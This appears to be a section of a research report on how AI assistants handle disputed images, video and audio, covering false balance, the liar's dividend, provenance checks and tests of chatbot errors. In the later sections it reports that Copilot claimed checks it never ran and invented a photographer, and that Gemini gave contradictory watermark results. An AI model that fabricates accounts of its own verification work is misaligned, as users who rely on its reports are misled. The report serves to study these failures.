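The point about sampling is fair, but the consistency is a weaker answer than it looks, because fact-checkers who share professional habits can make the same mistakes, and counting all inaccuracy as one category removes the differences of degree that worried the critics. Later evidence supports a narrower version of the objection. In Lim's data and in Markowitz's, fact-checkers agreed well about blatant falsehoods and much less about half-truths. That is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions in the middle of a scale, but not to give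 up on checking whether somebody said something or whether an event took place.

### From statements to files

Most of this research is about statements, largely political ones, and none of these studies gives a separate figure for disagreement about whether images, video or audio are authentic. Even in Wack and Warren's sample, only 5 per cent of the questions Grok answered were about whether a picture or video was authentic.

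These results may apply only partly to media authenticity. Whether a clip was fully generated by AI has a definite answer, even when nobody can find it, so if one fact-checker says it was and another says it wasn't, one of them is wrong. When two fact-checkers rate a political claim "Mostly False" and "Half True", both may have understood the facts. Whether someone altered a file is more like the political cases, because people have to decide how much editing counts.

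Other causes of disagreement could matter more for media. Snopes might label a genuine video with a false caption "Miscaptioned", while PolitiFact, which has no such rating, might call the claim "False". The two would agree, but someone who saw only the second rating could conclude that the video was fake. Timing is also likely to be a common cause, because an original file or a second camera angle can turn up days after the first verdict. The conflict between "Unproven" and "False" accounted for only 13 of Lee's 749 claims, but it resembles the conflict over the speaker in the Manipur recording.

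The Czech listening test described earlier lets us calculate agreement directly, though it tested two forensic examiners, not fact-checkers. They gave the same label to nine of the 32 sentences that were either genuine or from recordings cloned throughout with ElevenLabs. That is 28 per cent raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.05, hardly better than chance. The examiners worked by ear and could not answer "inconclusive", so this is close to a worst case, but it shows that people can disagree even when a question has a definite right answer.

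### How fact-checkers use detector scores

A check published on 29 October 2026 used detector scores as supporting evidence. A post on X had shared a video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing in a red dress and insisted that it wasn't AI. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced two account names visible in the video to Instagram. One led to an account labelled as an AI-generated profile, which had posted the clip on 16 October with an AI disclaimer. The caption named the video generator, Seedance 2.5.

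Lead Stories then uploaded ten seconds of the Instagram version to two detectors. Hive Moderation rated it 87.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated. Sightengine's moment-by-moment rating began at 4 per cent and rose quickly to 99. Its separate measure for manipulated faces stayed below 30 per cent for most of the clip but reached 96 at one point when the face was visible. Lead Stories explains that this measure needs a face to work on, and includes screenshots of the results.

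The opening paragraph sensibly puts the disclaimer first and then says that detectors "also" flagged the video. It is less careful with the scores, giving Sightengine's highest reading and leaving the 4 per cent for further down. Quoting the highest of many readings makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly gave a very high reading to one segment in 100, and its errors were independent, a genuine clip of 20 segments would have an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one such reading. The article also reports Hive's 87.5 per cent score as the likelihood that the video is AI-generated, without saying how often Hive is right when it gives that score.

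None of this puts the verdict in doubt, because the account that posted the clip had said how it was made. If that post had been deleted, the two detector results would have been the main evidence, and a fact-checker would have had to explain why one of them started at 4 per cent.

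## When do hedging and two-sided reporting mislead?

Lead Stories put its best evidence about the dancing video first, which was that the account posting the clip had labelled it as AI-generated. An article that gave the detector's 4 per cent reading as much space as that label would have contained nothing untrue, but it would have left readers unsure about the clip.

### Three errors about one video

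In this invented example, a video appears to show a minister taking an envelope of cash. Two laboratories examine the original phone file separately, by different methods, and call it authentic. A shop's security camera caught the same scene from another side. A third examiner, who has only a compressed copy from a messaging app, reports signs of manipulation. All this might justify about 95 per cent confidence that the video is authentic. An assistant could get it wrong in three ways:

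- False certainty: "The video is authentic, and there is no reason to doubt it."
- Excessive hedging: "With today's technology, nobody can know whether a video like this is real."
- False balance: "Forensic experts are divided over whether the video is authentic."

The third sentence is literally true, which makes it easy to defend. It misleads because readers will take "divided" to mean that the evidence is divided too.

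Excessive hedging and false balance both leave people with too much doubt. Stronger wording corrects excessive hedging, but false balance remains until the answer explains that the third examiner had a worse copy.

Doubt is an error only when it exceeds what the evidence warrants. "Experts are divided" would be a good summary if both sides had the original file and comparable records, neither had answered the other's reasons, and there were no footage from a second camera. A reader who came away unsure would then have understood the situation correctly.

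News organisations sometimes hold back a conclusion they have already reached. Terzian's *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* discusses a study of the BBC's coverage of the 2019 British election, when the Conservatives claimed to be building 40 new hospitals. The television news set the prime minister's claim against the Labour leader's rebuttal. The BBC's fact-checking page had concluded that 40 new hospitals were not being built, but television viewers didn't hear that.

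### What readers infer from two opposing experts

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, a link researchers had already discredited. The other three presented only the claims against a link, only the claims for one, or unrelated information. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

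Those readers' mistake is understandable because they knew only what their article told them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people would still make this mistake if they also saw exactly how many experts were on each side.

In the main experiment, 393 Americans each saw one statement about economics and the real opinions of a panel of leading economists.

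| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

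In half the conditions, participants saw only these figures. In the other half, they also read a short comment from an economist who agreed and another from one who disagreed, and were told that the comments had been chosen to show one from each side. The comments gave no new information about how many economists held each view, but people who read them perceived much less agreement among economists on the first two statements. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the last two statements, where economists were split.

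One of Koehler's questions asked how likely two economists picked at random were to share an opinion. Participants could have calculated the answer, which was about 87 per cent for the carbon tax and about 35 per cent for the minimum wage, but the comments distorted their estimates here as well. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant on its own, when people predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree. Perhaps they remembered the figures but had a weaker sense that the economists agreed.

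Koehler's other experiments used film reviews with the titles removed, and the effects were smaller. In the first, people who saw only the counts of good, mixed and bad reviews rated acclaimed films 35.4 points above mediocre ones on a 100-point scale. Adding the best and worst review reduced the gap to 34.3. In a later version, participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film, and the gap fell from 35.1 to 30.5. Koehler suggests the effect may be stronger in ordinary news, where a vivid quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

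Two-sided reporting doesn't always mislead readers. Koehler mentions a 2004 study in which quoting a dissenting expert had no reliable effect on how certain readers thought the science was, and a 2012 study in which opposing articles made readers less uncertain about one of the topics. But Koehler's economics experiment is hard to dismiss, because participants were misled even with the correct figures on the screen.

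There are several possible explanations. People may not allow for how a comment was selected. Two opposing quotations may pull their estimate towards the middle, or the conflict itself may make them less confident. Terzian's explanation is more charitable, and holds that readers are reasoning sensibly from what the news outlet has done. A respected outlet that gives someone airtime implies that the person is credible, and one that stages a debate implies that the question is open. In 2018 a BBC local radio station planned a debate on "Is climate change real?", and a listener who knew nothing else had some reason to conclude that scientists hadn't settled it. Terzian therefore blames the outlet more than the audience. The same argument applies to an assistant that opens an answer with "experts disagree".

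### Whether a weight-of-evidence statement repairs the damage

In a weight-of-evidence statement, journalists tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. This lets them mention a dissenting view without making it look equal to the consensus.

Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested the effects of two-sided reporting in three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian view gave lower estimates of how much experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. A statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight people gave to the contrarian. In Northwestern University's account of the research, Imundo and Rapp call such statements "a promising way" for journalists to reflect expert consensus.

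This looks more hopeful than Koehler's result, but the two studies make different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp asked whether a statement helps people who have already read a falsely balanced account. Koehler gave everyone exact figures and asked whether opposing comments still did harm. The statement could repair some of the damage and still leave readers worse off than if they had never seen the false balance.

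The form of the statement probably matters. According to Koehler's review, vague statements, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", don't fully remove the effect. In a study of beliefs about vaccines and autism, figures worked better with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. Showing comments in proportion to the number of experts behind them might also help, but Koehler has only proposed testing this.

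### From thousands of scientists to three laboratories

None of these experiments used conflicting forensic reports, and the findings carry over only in part.

A majority among a few laboratories can be weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that each laboratory is right 80 per cent of the time, that they work independently, and that the video was equally likely to be authentic or fake before any of them reported. If one laboratory reports that the video is authentic, the probability that it is authentic is 80 per cent. If two laboratories say it is authentic and one disagrees, the probability is still 80 per cent, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. "Two of the three laboratories" sounds like a consensus, but here it is no stronger evidence than a single report. Under the same assumptions, a split of 97 experts to three would leave practically no doubt.

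When only 2 per cent of a panel of economists disagree with the rest, quoting one economist from each side gives that small minority half of the space. This problem doesn't arise in a dispute between two forensic laboratories, because quoting both includes everyone involved. False balance in a forensic dispute usually comes instead from hiding a difference in the quality of the examinations, as when one examiner had the original file and the other had a copy of a copy.

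The pull towards the middle probably carries over to disputed media, and may be stronger there. Many people already have a view about vaccines or the climate, but few know anything about a clip that appeared this morning. Most readers have only the experts' word to go on, much like Koehler's participants judging an unnamed film. If one laboratory reports strong evidence of a fake and another reports "inconclusive", readers may split the difference, although the second report gives them no reason to.

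Weight-of-evidence statements are also harder to write for a single clip. A journalist covering climate change can cite surveys in which about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree. Nobody surveys audio examiners about one recording, so the assistant has to weigh the reports itself and may get it wrong. It should therefore state the fact that decided its judgement, so that readers can disagree.

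### The liar's dividend

Needless doubt about authentic evidence helps whoever the evidence embarrasses. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by calling such evidence fake. They argued that public awareness of deepfakes makes this claim more believable. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of him insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic.

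*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive remark. Some watched a short video of it and others read a transcript. They then saw either no response or an invented denial. One version of the denial stressed that it is hard to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. Afterwards, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

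The table gives the gain in support, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both formats. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied. A gain of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field.

| Scandal and denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, "hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text, "my opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 |
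| Video, "hard to know what is true" | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |
| Video, "my opponents are behind this" | No reliable gain | 0.14 |

For text, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent in the first experiment. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed. For video, three of the four tests detected no effect. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because politicians in the video groups had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, while those in the text groups only had to call the story false.

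It is less clear that the gain comes from blaming deepfakes or "fake news". When Schiff and colleagues compared claims of misinformation with a plain denial, the claims of misinformation did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Much of the gain may come from denial itself, which politicians used long before AI. The effect on belief is uncertain too. In one experiment that asked whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. Earlier experiments, which asked vaguer questions, found no reliable drop compared with when the politician said nothing.

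The video result is reassuring, but it may not still hold in late 2026. The last experiment was in November 2022, before anyone could make a convincing fake video at home in a few minutes. Between the first and last experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and one kind of denial began to work against video. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that the 2022 elections had made people more partisan.

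They didn't test audio-only recordings, which made up most of the items WITNESS's experts examined. A voice recording has no face or scene to recognise, so people might respond to it more as they do to text than to video.

One experiment offers a little evidence that a clear correction helps. Among participants who saw the politician's denial followed by a fact-check rejecting it, the gain in support disappeared. But the denial had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, so the fact-check had little to remove. None of the experiments tested an answer that repeats the denial and adds that the truth is hard to know. Such an answer would contain much the same message as the first kind of denial, but from a source with no obvious stake.

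### Claims of AI in 2026

*«Είναι AI»* (Greek for "It's AI"; Βλαχάκης, November 2026) describes how people dismiss genuine videos as AI-generated, with examples including Tesla and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

A politician can cast doubt on footage without disputing any particular video. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron complained that foreign politicians were spreading AI-generated images and false accounts of what happened. He didn't identify the images, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on reporting by the news agency AFP. He may have been right that some were fabricated. But nobody can check his accusation without knowing which images he meant, and it could make people doubt authentic footage of the riots too.

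Other denials don't concern authenticity. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports that Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, and that President Donald Trump initially suggested it could have been somebody else's Tomahawk. An examiner could authenticate the whole video without settling who fired the missile, and an assistant that cited Trump's remark as a reason to doubt the video would be misreporting him.

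A denial is usually only weak evidence that a video is fake. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of people would deny a damaging video if it were fake, and 60 per cent would deny it if it were authentic. A denial is then about 1.6 times as likely if the video is fake, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Someone who began with a 10 per cent chance of a fake should move to about 15 per cent. The ratio can be large only if people rarely deny authentic videos, and a politician facing a scandal has a strong reason to deny one, especially if the recording is clear.

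### When confidence fails

An assistant trying not to help liars may make the opposite error of treating one forensic report as settled fact. In January 2025 Truth Labs called the Manipur audio "a continuous recording", and for months no other forensic report on it was public. An assistant that repeated this finding as settled would have had to retract it by April 2026, when the Trust's own lawyer agreed that somebody had edited the clip. The retraction would have given people who relied on that answer a reason to doubt the assistant's next one, and it would have helped anyone who wanted to dismiss the whole recording.

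In 100 cases with evidence as strong as in the invented example of the minister's video, an assistant that always said "authentic" would be wrong about five times. One that always said "nobody can know" would never give the wrong answer, but it would withhold the right one about 95 times. Flat certainty is the worse policy only if each false "authentic" does more than 19 times as much harm as each withheld answer. That may be true when a verdict could start a riot, but may not be when someone is only curious. In either case, the assistant can avoid most of the harm from both policies by saying that the video is very probably authentic and explaining what doubt remains.

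Schipani argues in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science* that the public sees scientists as sources of indisputable facts who deserve trust only when they agree. If people see forensic examiners the same way, an honest report of a dispute will reduce trust in the examiners somewhat, even when nobody has done anything wrong. That tempts anyone summarising the evidence to leave out the dissenter, but doing so protects trust only until readers find the dissenting report.

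Dissenters are also sometimes right, as Gemini 3.8 Flash was about many of the WildAIGC-Bench fakes that every visual detector missed. Krawetz was wrong about Hansen's photograph, and the specialists who contradicted him had the raw file. A dissenter deserves more attention if they have something the others lack, such as an earlier copy, knowledge of the language or a method suited to the material. A dissenter with a worse copy and no answer to the other side's reasons deserves a sentence, along with an explanation of why their report carries little weight. Koehler's results suggest that even a clearly labelled minority view will shift some readers too far. That risk seems acceptable when the dissenter examined the file, and much less so when the dissent is only a denial.

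### When two-sided reporting is warranted

*How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (Gerken, 2019) describes a conflict in science journalism between the ideals of presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony. In a forensic dispute, these ideals are compatible when the answer to each of these four questions is yes.

1. Do the two sides give conflicting answers to the same question about the same material? If one examiner found editing and another identified the speaker, both findings belong in the answer, but not as rivals.
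2. Did both sides examine the evidence? A denial from the person shown is worth reporting as a denial, not as a second expert opinion.
3. Are they about equally well placed? One side may have a better copy or a stronger record on similar files, or it may have answered an objection that the other has dropped.
4. Do their findings, taken together, leave the matter roughly where it was? The Forensic Science Regulator's mildest phrase starts at a likelihood ratio of about 3, which makes a reasonable cut-off. Above it, the answer should lead with the conclusion that the evidence favours and then give the dissent.

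The cut-off is a convention, and most published reports don't contain the numbers needed to apply it, so answering the fourth question will often take a rough judgement. What is known about the file's source still counts, so passing all four questions doesn't make the file as likely to be fake as real, and the assistant should say so.

The dispute over the minister's video fails on the third question, and the one over Thiagarajan's second clip fails on the second. The dispute over Hansen's photograph might have passed at first, but not after specialists had compared the photograph with the raw file. In the Manipur case, the dispute over whether the voice is Singh's fails on the first question, because no laboratory is known to have said that it belongs to somebody else. The narrower disagreement over how far the editing undermines Truth Labs' voice comparison passes the first two questions.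 An outsider can't yet answer the other two with much confidence, so an assistant should give both laboratories' positions on that point without choosing between them.

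## What do AI assistants do now when asked whether something is real?

An assistant might answer in three ways. It can look at the picture or listen to the recording and judge for itself, check the file for provenance signals such as a watermark or signed metadata, or search for what other people have found. It can set out both laboratories' positions only if it searches and finds both reports.

Judging by eye, checking for a watermark and searching the web can give different answers about the same file. In July 2026, a picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. Someone judging it by eye could easily have believed it was real. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it. Once Snopes had published, a search would have been enough to learn that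 the picture was fake.

### What the leading assistants offer

Google's Gemini offers the most. When a user uploads a file and asks something like "Is this a real video?", Gemini looks for SynthID and, on the web and Android, for Content Credentials, according to Google's help page. It accepts videos under 90 seconds and allows about ten image checks a day. In May 2026 Google announced similar checks for Search and Chrome (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). When Google announced the video check, it said that Gemini would also use its own reasoning, so a single reply can mix a watermark result with Gemini's opinion about the picture.

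Gemini recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, although other companies now use the watermark too. The separate SynthID Detector also covers content from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and is now open to everyone rather than only to journalists and other testers (Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*). Gemini could therefore find no watermark in a picture made with ChatGPT, while the Detector finds one. Each result would be correct for the content that tool covers, but an assistant that found both online could easily report them as a conflict.

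Content Credentials can cause a similar misunderstanding. Gemini may call a file's credentials invalid because somebody tampered with the file's history, because the credentials follow a version of the standard older than 2.2, or because they come from a product that isn't on the approved list. The word "authentic" can mislead too, because according to Google Cloud's documentation, even an AI-generated image counts as authentic under this standard if valid credentials describe how it was made.

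OpenAI puts its check on a separate web page, which accepts images, audio files and PDFs and looks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, surveyed such tools and found that journalists were testing screenshots from videos because the page couldn't check video.

Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, says that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and does not receive the image's metadata. Claude also refuses to name people in pictures, so it can't confirm from a photo alone that a man shown taking an envelope is a government minister.

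Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Grok would be able to look for traces of AI in a video's data and then search the internet for the video's origin, according to BestMediaInfo's *Elon Musk says X’s Grok will soon identify*. xAI, which develops Grok, doesn't appear to have announced the feature's release.

| Assistant | Judging the file | Provenance check | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Yes, alongside the watermark check | In the chat | Yes |
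| ChatGPT | Attempts it if asked | On a separate OpenAI page | Yes |
| Claude | Anthropic advises against relying on it | None for uploaded images | Yes |
| Grok | Attempts it if asked | None announced | Yes |

How well watermark checks work depends on what has happened to the file. When a reporter at Indicator gave Gemini ten lightly edited screenshots of its own images, it recognised them all, but it was wrong about a picture that a student had heavily cropped and distorted. EBU found that SynthID could miss a photograph of a screen. Meta has its own watermark and public checker. The checker missed 55 per cent of the Meta AI images that Reuters cropped, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Image Detector Fails to Identify Cropped AI-Generated Images* (2026).

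### Full Fact's test on live claims

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking AI assistants about claims it was checking. Its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, and put it to the models just before Full Fact published its article and again afterward. They used three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4.

In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Each entry covers one claim, which several models may have got wrong. The 33 earlier errors fall into these groups:

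| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Called a fake or edited picture or video genuine | 14 |
| Matched a real picture or video to the wrong event | 10 |
| Took a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 |
| Made a mistake about something other than a picture or video | 6 |

The models accepted fakes far more often than they rejected real footage, but that may partly be because Full Fact, a charity that investigates suspicious pictures, gave them many chances to accept a fake and few to reject something genuine. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can work out an error rate. As the ten mismatched events show, even a perfect detector of AI images would leave many of these questions unanswered.

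Both companies that replied objected to the method. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had given the models links to social media posts rather than the files. If the models couldn't open those links, they may have answered without access to the pictures. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could find published fact-checks, so the retest shows little about what Gemini would have told someone when the claims first appeared.

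Publication improved some of the models' answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected its answer afterwards, but two Gemini models continued to call an AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, real.

### People and models on evidence photos

A test that gives equal attention to real and fake pictures better shows whether models lean toward calling pictures real or fake. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators made matching fakes from the descriptions. The researchers then showed pictures from this set to 136 members of the public and four models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B.

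People were right 64.8 per cent of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. The models never called a real photo fake, but they missed most of the fakes from the harder generators and caught an average of only 5.9 per cent of those from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

When one of these models labels a picture that may have come from that generator "real", the label is almost no evidence that the picture is authentic. Its likelihood ratio of 0.94 would lower a 50 per cent suspicion of a fake to about 48 per cent. A "fake" label is more informative. Its ratio would be about 3 even at the highest false-alarm rate compatible with no mistakes on 200 real photographs. However, those photographs came from public collections and web searches, and some may have been in the models' training data.

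The four models tended to make the same mistakes, and these were largely unrelated to the mistakes people made. Asking a second chatbot is therefore less useful than asking a careful person.

A provenance check might have caught many of the fakes the models missed. Google said in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that it would attach signed metadata to Gemini 3 Pro Image's pictures in several of its products. A model that looks only at the picture doesn't use that metadata, even when its own company's tools made the picture. AFP found chatbots in Asia calling fabricated photos authentic, including some they had made themselves, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images they created*.

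None of these tests includes GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. The WildAIGC-Bench tests described earlier included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and general-purpose models were still far from reliable on them.

### Two tests from 2025

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ten genuine news photographs to seven chatbots: two ChatGPT models, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked whether each photograph was real, and where, when and by whom it was taken. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot got the same number of queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers.

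Every chatbot called at least one of the real photographs AI-generated. Tan and colleagues found the opposite tendency, so we can't assume that assistants always err towards "real". The chatbots the Tow Center tested could search, and several of the false alarms came from searches that found nothing. GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza fake because it couldn't find the picture at Reuters or any other reputable outlet.

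The other test covers the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that reached more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and dared other users to ask Grok, but when he asked Grok himself, its answer contradicted his claim.

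### Inventing evidence and changing the answer

AI assistants sometimes make up their account of who examined what. This does particular harm when experts disagree, because a person who can't judge the forensic evidence has to rely on that account.

In the Tow Center's worst example, Copilot was asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. It claimed to have extracted metadata, run three reverse image searches, modelled the position of the sun and checked copyright records, and it concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. The file was a screenshot with no metadata. In Full Fact's test, ChatGPT similarly wrongly matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage from a named Israeli outlet, and gave a date and a street in Tel Aviv.

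When two laboratories disagree, a metadata check invented by an AI assistant would look like a third examination. If it supported one side, readers might think it settled the matter.

Assistants also change their answers. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The homeland security secretary had already posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was calm. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes what happened when reporters uploaded both versions to Gemini.

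1. Gemini said that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the crying version, and that the calm version appeared to be the original.
2. Asked again later that day, it called the White House picture authentic and didn't mention SynthID. It described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits the other version.
3. Less than an hour later, it said that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google's AI.

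The first and third answers contradict each other about a watermark, and Google never explained why. Gemini seems to have based the second on looking at a picture, possibly the wrong one. A reader who saw only that answer could not have known that Gemini had skipped the check they asked for.

Seeing a chatbot contact a detection tool doesn't guarantee that its answer is about the right file. When Schenk investigated the fault, since fixed, that made Gemini repeat its first result, the chat window briefly showed Gemini contacting a detection tool each time, but the answer was still about the earlier file. The SynthID Detector is now open to everyone, so people can also check for the watermark without a chatbot.

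There was never much doubt that the White House picture was doctored. The version showing the activist calm was public, her lawyer was there and said she hadn't cried, and the White House called its own post a meme. The watermark could only show which company's tool had been used. An assistant that treated Gemini's three answers as three expert opinions would have made the doctoring look uncertain.

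An assistant should change its answer when a fact-check or an original file appears. But it should say what changed, because otherwise users can't tell a correction from an inconsistency.

### Relying on whatever the search finds

An assistant that searches the web depends on what is online and which pages it opens. In Full Fact's test, one Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London. But it then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, and supported this with links to fake news articles.

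Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave language models web pages that reached opposite conclusions. The models of that time relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

An assistant could easily mislead a user about the Manipur recording. In an August 2026 headline, LiveLaw called the clips "manipulated", which closely matches the question "Were the Manipur tapes manipulated?" An assistant that stopped at the headline would answer yes, and the user might conclude that the voice wasn't Singh's.

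Failing to find evidence can also mislead. The clip may have appeared an hour ago, or a second laboratory's report may be available only in a court file or in another language. In that situation, an assistant can safely say "I found only one forensic report", but not "experts agree".

### How often models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in which a model can answer each question or decline. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have admitted it didn't know.

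In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from around the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. In late October, Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a rate of 59 per cent at maximum effort, although *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks it second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for how many facts it gets right.

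The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so combining the published figures shows roughly how each model handled every 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly answered or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |

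(Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Claude Fable 5.1 got nine more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also got 17 more wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone who wants help with a quiz might prefer Fable, but someone deciding whether to publish a leaked recording would probably prefer Gemini, which made a quarter as many mistakes.

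These rates apply only loosely to contested media, because the test measures what a model remembers, while an assistant asked about a disputed clip usually has reports to read. A model can also get a low rate by being too cautious, since one that declined every question would score zero. Answering "I can't tell" is also a failure if two laboratories have examined the original file and agree. CJR noted that the chatbots often hedged with phrases such as "appears to be" even when they had correctly called a photograph real.

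### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both deal with honesty and balance in general terms.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec tell the assistant to take an objective point of view by default. When a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones in proportion to how widely people accept them or how well the facts support them. It should also express uncertainty when that could affect what the user does. The first version, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

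The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even if this conflicts with the position of an official body. It counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. It also asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, but to avoid false balance and state clear empirical findings plainly.

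These aims are sensible, and an assistant that met them would avoid most of the errors described so far. But they leave a lot undecided when forensic experts disagree.

The more widely accepted of two views can have less factual support. When Krawetz said that Hansen's photograph was a composite, many websites could have repeated the claim before anyone outside the competition had compared the raw file. An assistant that weighted each view by its acceptance would then have favoured Krawetz, even though whoever had the file had better evidence.

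The ranking of answers doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next, so an assistant can't use it to decide when not to answer. Suppose a hedged answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the assistant should answer. If a wrong answer would do four times that much harm, the assistant should answer only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent, so here it should say nothing.

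Claude may disagree with official bodies, but it still needs a reason to. In the Manipur case, the two laboratories that gave no opinion on the speaker are public, and the one that named Singh is private. Claude can't analyse the recording as they did. It can notice that one finding rests on an assumed 50 per cent prior, or that another doesn't answer the question people are asking, but it has much less basis for deciding whether the editing distorted the vowels.

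Most importantly, both documents treat clear evidence differently from ambiguous evidence, so the assistant has to decide which kind it has before it can follow them. Forensic experts often disagree about whether the evidence is clear. For example, one laboratory may think a recording is good enough to identify a speaker while another doesn't. An assistant that calls the recording "ambiguous" has sided with the second laboratory.

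## What should the answer say, and in what words?

An assistant can weigh two forensic reports well and still give the user the wrong idea, because readers don't always take "probably" or "85 per cent" as the writer meant it. There seem to be no published experiments on how to word forensic disputes. But researchers have tested how people respond to doubt in news articles and AI answers, and the results count against several common phrasings.

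### How readers take uncertainty

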